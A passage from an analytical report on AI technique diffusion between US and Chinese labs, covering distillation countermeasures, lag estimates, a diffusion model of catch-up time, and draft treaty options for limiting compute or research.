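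Sanctions remain mostly a threat. A House committee unanimously approved a bill in April 2026 to identify and punish distillers, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions and trade blacklisting. Blacklisting alone might not stop an American company from giving a Chinese developer access to its models, because export law may not cover such access. CNAS therefore proposes using the president's emergency powers, first against the middlemen who resell access and then, if necessary, against the developers. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, so a ban on serving them would add little, and cutting them off from American banks would hurt them more.

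Anthropic made the first claim of a large success against distillation on 12 October 2026. It wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that "early evidence" suggested its new methods had "reduced the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%". The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that this reduction is in reasoning tokens, and that its safety system wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue.

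Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the figure, and the company can't easily count extraction it fails to detect. The range is also wide. A 99% fall from the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would leave 1.5 million, but a 90% fall would leave 15 million, nearly as many as it attributed to three companies together in February. Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, judging their safeguards weaker.

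If the fall is real and other American companies match it, the next generation of Chinese models will be a rough test of the advisory's claim. Models that depended on distillation should improve more slowly, though new limits on chips could have the same effect.

### The answers that are already out

A company can hide its model's reasoning, but it has to show customers the answers, and a rival can train a model on any answer worth paying for. Customers publish some of these answers as code, articles and shared datasets, which any developer can collect from the web. A developer can therefore train a model on a rival's outputs without opening an account with that rival.

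A lab can also buy a rival model's answers. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediary services through which people used Claude. Those people may have been doing ordinary work, so Anthropic would have had no reason to block them. Tom's Hardware considers this trade much harder to stop than direct extraction. A law against selling such records could restrain vendors in the United States, but not those abroad.

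Chinese developers can also learn from each other. Once one of them has trained a model on Claude's answers and released its weights, the rest can legally distil that model whenever they like. Old answers lose value as newer models improve, but slowly enough to remain useful. The 10,750 examples from Shanghai can still train a model today, long after OpenAI replaced o1 with better models.

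## How long techniques take to reach a rival

A rival can start collecting a new model's answers the day the model is released. The method behind those answers usually takes longer to reach a rival, and how much longer is hard to say because laboratories seldom record where an idea came from. The best-documented case is reasoning training, the method behind OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own version 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

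### From o1-preview to R1

| Date | Release | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI's full o1 | 84 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, with its paper, and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

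DeepSeek claimed in November that its preview model matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. People could use the model on the company's website, but DeepSeek did not release the weights or a paper until January. Alibaba released QwQ's weights at once but explained little about how it trained the model.

OpenAI had given its rivals a rough idea of how o1 worked. It published charts of the gains from reinforcement learning and several complete examples of the model's reasoning, in which the model switched to another approach when the one it was trying was failing. OpenAI did not reveal what it had rewarded, which algorithm it had used or which problems it had trained on. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, an approach that DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

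Most of the ingredients were already public. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that models answer hard questions better when they write out the steps. Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google described STaR, in which a model attempts many problems and then trains on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In May 2023 OpenAI published a method for grading each step of a solution, along with 800,000 human judgements that anyone could download. ByteDance researchers tried reinforcement learning with the correct answer as the reward in January 2024, and DeepSeek published GRPO the next month. o1 added evidence that models kept improving when a developer used far more compute for this kind of training.

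DeepSeek described its own discovery as showing that reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason, and said its work was the first open research to do so. The company took the V3 base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and gave it no worked solutions. It rewarded the model only for reaching the right answer and for keeping its reasoning separate from that answer. During training, this version, called R1-Zero, improved its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer.

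That claim is a little too strong. The Singapore team that corrected GRPO found that V3's base model sometimes rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning, so the training may have strengthened an existing behavior.

### Copying or independent discovery

In the week that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Both statements could be true, since a company can work out a method itself and still collect answers from a rival's model.

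Moonshot had part of the idea behind OpenAI's o1 before o1 came out. Flood Sung, a Moonshot researcher, wrote in early 2025 that a colleague had found more than a year earlier, in tests with arithmetic, that training a model on long written reasoning helped. The company gave the idea low priority because long answers are slow and expensive to produce, and returned to it after o1's release. Moonshot learned from OpenAI mainly that the method was worth the money, although the release dates alone would suggest that it had copied the method.

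Even a very short delay can occur without any copying. Suppose six rivals are working on the same problem, each with a constant chance of success that would give it an answer in two years on average. Once the leader has succeeded, the average waits are:

First rival to follow: 24/6 = 4 months

Fourth rival to follow: 24 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3), about 23 months

Chance could therefore easily produce one quick follower, but it would be less likely to produce four. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot all released reasoning models within 130 days of o1's release, so they probably had a common cause. The most obvious candidate is o1 itself, though base models may also have become good enough for the method to work at about the same time everywhere. This argument depends on the number of serious competitors, because with twenty instead of six, chance alone would produce a fourth follower after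 only about five months.

A detail that two laboratories were unlikely to choose separately, like the architecture that 01.AI's Yi-34B shared with Llama, would be better evidence of copying. OpenAI has not published enough about o1 for outsiders to check whether DeepSeek's work shares such a detail. Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI matters to a government considering barriers, because if DeepSeek was about to make the discovery by itself, restrictions on papers or people could not have delayed it.

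The starting date is also debatable. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, the name the press used for o1 before its release. Measured from the first report, the gap to R1 is 14 months instead of four. OpenAI had also announced o3, its next reasoning model, before DeepSeek released R1.

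### How many months behind

Nobody regularly measures how long techniques take to reach a rival. The usual substitute is how long ago the leading models performed as well as a follower's models do now. Epoch AI estimates this with an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), does so for hacking skills.

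| Comparison | Measured by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models behind best closed ones, October 2025 estimate | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| The same, models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open models behind closed ones on cyber tasks, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
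| The same, two leading open models of 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |

The gap between open and closed models only roughly matches the gap between China and the United States, because Meta made some of the best open models before 2025 and a few strong Chinese models are closed. The leading open models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, so the recent four-month figure is a fair estimate of the Chinese lag on general tests. The seven-month average covers a longer period, including the early years when American developers were much further ahead.

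These numbers are less precise than they look. Epoch AI estimates that open models have recently trailed closed ones by four months, or eight points on its index. But it also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The difference may arise because the frontier moves in jumps, which affect an average in months differently from an average in points.

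The scores of individual models are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, compared with 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model from five months earlier. The plausible range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which would place it anywhere from about eight months behind the best American models to roughly level with them.

For its cyber estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it used few simulated networks.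 It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later tests suggest that the gap on cyber tasks has not closed further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that puts GLM-5.3, then the best open model for these tasks, six to seven months behind. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

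Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch AI's index, the lag would be seven or eight months instead of four. The data are patchy, though, and some private testers may have run the open models through hosting companies that degraded them.

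### Why a test score is a poor clock for a technique

A laboratory can understand a technique long before its test scores show it. Epoch AI notes that a developer who knew a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. If scores lagged by four months, learning the method would then have taken only one. A shortage of chips can also keep a laboratory's scores low even if it knows everything its rival does. Distillation, by contrast, raises scores without passing on the technique.

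Publication dates are a more direct measure, at least for published techniques. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used to train Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek used or drew on 17 of them for V3, and had developed five of those itself. Of the other twelve, eleven came from abroad, including seven wholly or partly from the United States. Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so the list probably overstates the Chinese share.

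The most recent of the borrowed techniques trains a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. Researchers in France and the United States published it on 30 April 2024, and DeepSeek used a modified version in V3 eight months later, in late December. V3 also used a method from Singapore for reducing the time chips sit idle and an American method for training with 8-bit numbers, which were 13 and 14 months old. The median age of the twelve techniques was more than three years. These ages are upper limits on the delay, because DeepSeek may have tried a technique or used it in an earlier model well before V3.

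GRPO took longer to cross in the other direction. The Allen Institute's model of March 2025 came 13 months after DeepSeek's paper. American researchers could read the paper throughout that time, but they had little reason to pick GRPO over the many alternatives until R1's results showed what GRPO could do. A technique can therefore be public for a year without spreading, and then laboratories can change what they do within weeks of hearing about a striking result.

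### How much efficiency stays inside a company

If techniques spread instantly, developers with the same amount of compute would build about equally good models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested how closely this holds in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then split the differences in score into four parts: compute, progress shared by all developers, an advantage specific to the company, and a remainder specific to the individual model.

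ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is the training compute. δ is the same for all models released in the same period, ν is the same for all models from one company, and ε is specific to each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

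Dividing an effect by β converts it into compute. For shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024:

10^(δ/β) = 10^(0.692/0.789), about 7.5

On average, a developer in the last period needed 7.5 times less compute to reach the same score than one in the first. This gain is the part of progress that had spread among developers. Converting it into a yearly rate would be unwise because the estimated gain for the middle period is already slightly higher than for the last. Taken literally, the estimates mean that shared efficiency rose between the first and middle periods and then stalled.

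The differences between companies are much larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Nvidia and Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. They conclude that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

Besides secret techniques, the company effect includes good training data and help from larger "teacher" models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made its Minitron model, one of the most efficient in the study, by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original. The study counts the compute used to train the small model but not its teacher. A rival who copied the training method without the teacher would fall well short of a 60-fold gain.

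The estimates are also least certain for the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79. Within a single company, after allowing for release date and compute, a model near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom, so even a company with excellent techniques evidently doesn't always get their full benefit.

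At the frontier, compute mattered far more than techniques. The best model's training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate, but they found a similar pattern when they excluded such estimates.

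The data stop in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, because training compute alone would miss the extra computing those models do when they answer. The results therefore don't cover the reasoning technique that crossed between OpenAI and DeepSeek that winter. A company effect is also an average over the whole period, so it cannot show whether a particular secret leaked after three months or never leaked. Because the leading American laboratories are now so secretive, the same analysis of newer models might show that more of the progress stays inside companies.

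### What a follower short of chips gets from an idea

Techniques like the transformer save a larger share of compute as models grow, so they favour whoever has more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such techniques produced most of the past efficiency gains. These techniques could account for a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency over the LSTM at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that improvement came from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule.

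Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute, and a new technique makes each unit of compute worth 30 times as much at the leader's scale but only ten times as much at the follower's. If both adopt it on the same day, the leader's advantage grows from tenfold to thirtyfold:

(10 × 30)/(1 × 10) = 30

By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues removed several smaller post-2017 improvements from a transformer, it lost about the same proportion of its efficiency at every size they tried. This suggests that a follower gets the full benefit of routine improvements but falls behind on the rare large ones, though the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters.

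DeepSeek seems to have gained much of the benefit of reasoning training with less compute than the leader, OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

A follower also needs chips to find new techniques of its own, but perhaps not many. Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in each of the 36 original papers. About half the techniques needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or no more hardware than eight H100 chips. The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Nine techniques required almost no training, mainly because they perform the same calculations more efficiently and so need only a short test on many machines. Barnett infers that American chip controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of techniques in rival countries. If he is right,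 most laboratories with a few hundred chips could realistically discover techniques independently.

Discovery took more compute than these totals, because papers usually leave out failed experiments. The list also excludes reasoning training and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. Published experiments are using more compute over time. DeepSeek's work on its attention method, MLA, used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly 4,000 times as many as the transformer paper and about 5% of what the company later used to train V3. Excluding techniques that needed almost no compute, Barnett finds that the compute needed to develop a technique has grown about 2.5-fold a year. He projects that the typical new technique of 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which a large Chinese company could spare more easily than a university could.

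## How closing a channel changes the lead

Two measures describe how far a follower is behind the leader. The lead is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the catch-up time is a forecast and therefore more uncertain. Closing a channel can lengthen both, but not by the same amount.

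The distinction matters to a government considering slowing down its own AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who want tighter export controls and measures against distillation so that the United States can get far enough ahead to slow down safely. None of them had a clear answer for how far ahead that would be. If a follower depends heavily on copying, Amodei's limit is too strict, because the catch-up time can be much longer than the lead.

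### Learning faster from further behind

The standard model of a follower comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They started from the observation that better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner, and suggested that education helps people judge which new ideas are worth trying. Their model compares the best technology known with the technology in use:

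speed of improvement = c × (best technology known − technology in use)

The number c rises with education. A country far behind improves quickly because it has a lot left to adopt, then slows down as it catches up. If the best technology keeps advancing at a steady percentage rate, the country ends up improving at the same rate and stays a constant proportion behind. If the best technology stops advancing, the gap shrinks towards zero.

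For AI, c would depend on the follower's engineers as well as on how much the leader lets out. A follower could therefore make up for a closed channel by getting better at using the techniques that still reach it. But the country in this model does no research of its own, so it can never fully catch up with the leader, let alone overtake it. Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple".

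### Adding the follower's own research

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the missing research. In the simplest version of the model:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. All the channels together make up δ, so closing one lowers δ.

Suppose the leader halts. The gap now shrinks at the follower's speed, and the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. Its speed starts at a + δG and falls by the same proportion every month. It draws level when the gap is zero, which is when its speed has fallen to a. If that takes T months:

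(a + δG) × e^(−δT) = a

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

If the leader instead keeps moving at a steady speed v, the gap stops changing once the follower moves at the same speed:

v = a + δG

G = (v − a)/δ

Gan fills in these formulas with estimates from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and its guess is that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The figures below assume a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Unless the text credits a figure to someone, it was calculated for this report with Gan's formulas and is not a published estimate.

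Let one unit of progress be what the leader achieves in a month, so v = 1 and a six-month lead is a gap of 6. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt:

a + 6δ = 1

ln(1 + 6δ/a)/δ = 12

The solution is δ ≈ 0.133 and a ≈ 0.20. Diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month, which at a six-month lead supplies about 80% of the follower's progress (6 × 0.133). On its own, the follower would move at a fifth of the leader's speed. Catching up takes twice as long as the lead because the follower covers the first part of the gap quickly by copying, then has to finish mostly through its own slow research.

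### What closing a channel buys

Halving δ raises the catch-up time to about 16 months. Ending diffusion raises it to about 29.5 months, the time the follower would need to cover six units at a speed of 0.20. If the leader keeps moving, halving δ eventually doubles the lead, from six months to 12.

The lead grows slowly after the closure. A year later, it would be about 9.3 months. A leader that halted then would have about 21 months before the follower caught up, compared with 16 if it had halted on the day of the closure. Closing a channel early therefore helps more than closing it just before a halt.

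Nobody knows how much each channel carries. Suppose three channels each carry a third of the flow and one closes. The effect on the lead depends on whether the follower can get the same things another way.

| Change | Catch-up time if the leader halts at once | Eventual lead if the leader keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months |
| One of three channels closes, half its flow moves to the others | 13.1 months | 7.2 months |
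| One of three channels closes, none of its flow moves | 14.5 months | 9 months |
| Diffusion halves | 16.3 months | 12 months |
| Diffusion ends | 29.5 months | keeps growing |

If half the lost flow moves to other channels, the closure adds about one month to the catch-up time instead of two and a half. Some of it probably would move. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports OpenAI's claim that its testers now recover its models' hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But the article also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when they trained on the result. Customers can also still see a coding model's actions, such as which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on those.

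Gan's full model gives somewhat smaller effects, because the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a stand-in for chip restrictions, raises it to 13.5. The comparison doesn't show which policy is better, since Gan leaves out their costs and feasibility.

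### Where the 80% comes from

The 80% is calculated from the two inputs, not measured, and fairly small changes in them change it a lot. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, Gan calculates that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. Epoch AI's figure for the average Chinese lag, seven months, would give about 70%.

The reasoning is also partly circular. The AI Futures Project gave no method for its one-year estimate, but justified it by saying that much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. The formula gives diffusion a large share when we use that estimate, but this result mostly repeats the original judgement.

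Chip counts allow a rough check that doesn't rely on the one-year guess. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. A follower with a sixteenth of the compute would then do its own research at a quarter of the leader's speed. With a six-month lead, diffusion would supply the other 75%, and the catch-up time would be about 11 months. That is close to the first answer, but it depends just as much on an assumption, in this case about how compute affects the pace of research.

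Using its own method, the think tank estimates that an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that the follower recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation. If so, ending distillation would roughly double the lead, which would then stop growing. In Gan's simple model, the lead instead grows by 0.8 months every month once diffusion ends, because the model holds both research speeds constant and a follower with fewer chips is always slower. But if both sides' chips keep multiplying at the same rate, the follower reaches the leader's present amount of compute some months later, and that delay doesn't grow. I find a limited lead more believable while chips are still multiplying, which makes the last row of the table the least reliable.

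### If the follower does more of its own research

The simple model also leaves out the follower's response. When a channel closes, the follower might put more people and chips into research. East German industries that received less stolen technology, for instance, applied for more patents.

Suppose diffusion halves and the follower raises its own research speed by about 60% in response, from 0.20 to 0.33. The catch-up time returns to 12 months, so the closure gives the leader no extra time to halt. Under Gan's assumption about compute, the follower would need about 2.6 times as many chips for research, which it may not have if it is already short of them.

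A stronger response from the follower could leave the leader worse off. To keep the lead at six months, the follower would have to triple its own research speed, to 0.60. The catch-up time would then fall from 12 months to 7.7, because the follower's own research does not slow as the gap closes. Gan's full model gives almost the same figure, 7.6 months, for a follower that gets only about two-fifths of its progress from diffusion. The time the leader could halt before being caught would shrink by more than four months, and someone watching only test scores would see no effect from the closure.

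Tripling the speed would take nearly nine times the research compute, so China probably couldn't do it quickly. It is more plausible over several years, with more domestic chips.

### If closing the channel slows the leader

Gan's equation treats capability as a single number, so techniques flow only from leader to follower. But a country that is behind on average can still be ahead on a particular method. American developers use DeepSeek's training method GRPO, for example. ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese inventions help American laboratories, but argues that American inventions far outnumber Chinese ones.

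Closing a channel in both directions would therefore slow the leader somewhat. Secrecy could slow it more if researchers can no longer discuss their work or foreign recruits stay away. If a closure halved diffusion but also slowed the leader by a tenth, the capability gap would eventually settle at 10.5 units instead of 12. The leader would have to slow by about 40% before the gap returned to its original six units.

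On these numbers, the leader could slow its own progress quite a lot and still end up further ahead of its rival. But it would reach every level of capability later, which is a loss unless it wanted to slow down anyway.

If the leader deliberately slows down, the follower slows too because it has less to copy. If the leader halved its speed while all the channels stayed open, the follower would eventually move at half speed too and would never overtake. The gap would still shrink, cutting the follower's catch-up time to about 6.8 months. In this model, the follower overtakes only if the leader's speed falls below that of the follower's own research, which is a fifth of the leader's original speed.

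### When chips are frozen but research continues

Gan mainly studies a pause in which both sides stop improving their models while their stocks of chips keep growing. The gap stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close it by secretly resuming work. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. If compute is frozen instead and research continues, growing chip stocks no longer speed up the follower's research, but techniques keep improving and crossing between the two sides.

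Under such a freeze, the simple model's constant speeds are more realistic. Dividing the settled gap by the leader's speed gives the lead in months, and putting the same gap into the formula for T gives the catch-up time:

lead = (1 − a/v)/δ

catch-up time = ln(v/a)/δ

The two research speeds affect the lead only through their ratio. If a freeze slowed both countries in the same proportion, the lead would stay at six months and the catch-up time at 12 months. Halving diffusion would still eventually double both. But the follower might need spare chips to test what it copies, in which case the freeze itself would lower δ somewhat.

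The result changes if the agreement gives both sides equal chips and their researchers are equally good. Then a equals v, and nothing sustains the lead except what the leader already knows. Starting from six months, the lead after one year would be:

All channels open: 1.2 months

Diffusion halved: 2.7 months

No diffusion: 6 months

If both powers had equal chips, closing channels would preserve an existing lead but not create one. Better AI models may speed up research, as Gan assumes. A six-month lead would then stay at six months without diffusion, but the capability gap would widen because each month would bring more progress than the last.

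If the freeze leaves one side with more chips, the choice of measure also affects whether the gap appears to close. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, study developers who use the same techniques but spend different amounts on compute. They prove that the developers' scores eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100. The gap can last or grow on a measure with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete.

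By one estimate, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A developer with ten times its rival's chips would then make about 30% fewer errors. When the rival gets 10% of the questions wrong, the leader gets 7% wrong, a difference of three points. Once shared techniques have cut the rival's errors to 1%, the difference is only 0.3 points. But on a long task, where one mistake can ruin the result, making 30% fewer errors could still be a large advantage.

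## What a treaty could restrict or open

A treaty between the United States and China could limit computing power without restricting AI techniques, ban research into better techniques, or require both sides to show each other their research. American researchers have worked out the second and third options in some detail. The two governments have not agreed to any of the three.

### Capping compute and nothing else

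If a treaty caps only compute, companies can still publish or withhold their methods, hire each other's staff and download each other's open models. National laws on exports and trade secrets stay as they are.

The effect on the leader depends on how the treaty divides the chips. If both sides may use the same amount, the follower gains most, because it is no longer short of chips and can keep copying techniques. If the treaty freezes each side's present stock, the leader keeps its larger share. Either way, good techniques become more valuable, so laboratories have more reason to keep theirs secret and to steal from rivals.

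Some people would accept that. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposals, one contributor preferred to restrict compute heavily and let research continue at whatever pace scarce chips allow. The contributor guessed that this might leave 15 to 30 years before superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but gave no calculation.

Inspectors looking for a secret programme under such a treaty would look for buildings, electricity use and chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may struggle to find one with fewer than 100. Better techniques make cheating harder to detect because they reduce the number of chips a cheat needs. If techniques become three times as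 efficient each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need:

After five years: 10,000/3⁵, about 41 chips

After six years: 10,000/3⁶, about 14 chips

A cap would probably slow progress, but the treaty would still have to keep lowering its limits, and inspectors would eventually have to visit small companies and university departments. Scher and colleagues warn that even consumer computers could become dangerous in the end.

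### Banning the research

A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because the institute fears that people would lose control of it. The agreement would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and put runs above 10²² under supervision. It would also restrict research, because better techniques would otherwise let developers keep advancing towards superintelligence within these limits.

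The draft covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. It lists four kinds:

- methods of training general-purpose models that would make them much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods of training outside monitored data centres or evading the limits on compute
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
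- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit, and it could change these categories later. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general. That exemption would be hard to apply. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, so the work might have qualified.

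A treaty could bar governments from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and from letting anyone under their jurisdiction conduct it. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the United States, a ban on publishing would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. The draft treaty cites the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

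Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American technological lead. The United States would still keep some advantage, because its companies could go on running their existing models and a follower couldn't lawfully train a new one above the limit to match them. The country that expected to lose the race would gain most, because it would no longer fall further behind.

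The leader would find it harder to keep using unpublished methods in secret. Inspectors would check that the smaller training runs used only approved techniques, so a laboratory would presumably have to show them any unpublished method or stop using it.

### Why research is harder to check than chips

A frontier data centre needs a large building, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips from a few manufacturers. But a technique may begin as one person's idea, and testing it can take very little equipment. Eight H100 chips were enough for about half the techniques in Barnett's study, and the draft agreement lets anyone own 16 of them without supervision.

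Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. People who reported violations would get legal protection and, if needed, asylum abroad.

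A country could also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either could apparently veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no member asked for a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

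Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret research effort but think they might miss one with only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. This may be too optimistic about large efforts. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments grasped its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. His case is a good argument for protecting informants.

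Outsiders can also detect a secret programme when its scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A research ban would remove this clue, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too.

### Inspectors who learn too much

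Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an arms race costs both of them so much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue, as Gan summarises it, that this is because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's security. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals too much to the rival, the two sides will not sign.

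Iraq, for example, had some reason to fear United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Inspectors can check chips without learning much about techniques. For instance, they can measure a data centre's power use or require slow connections between its chips, which let companies run a finished model but make training a new one impractical. To judge whether a training method is new, however, an inspector has to understand it and will remember it afterwards. Auditors who spent months beside a rival's engineers would also pick up some of their know-how, much as the physicists Collins studied learned to build a laser from people who had a working one.

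The draft agreement requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and relies more on automated checks at sensitive sites. Such rules protect files better than ideas, because an inspector who takes no files from a laboratory can still describe a formula like GRPO's to colleagues at home.

In Gan's model, the cost of inspection could limit an agreement even without such leaks. As chips accumulate during a pause, each country has less time to respond to cheating, so it needs closer monitoring. An agreement is worth keeping only while that monitoring costs each side no more than it gains from the pause.

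| Cost of monitoring in Gan's example | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Half the assumed cost | 31.8 months |
| The assumed cost | 18.9 months |
| Twice the assumed cost | Not at all |

These durations depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact numbers. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it reveals. Including those secrets would probably shorten the durations, unless the two countries had already agreed to disclose them.

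### Opening the research

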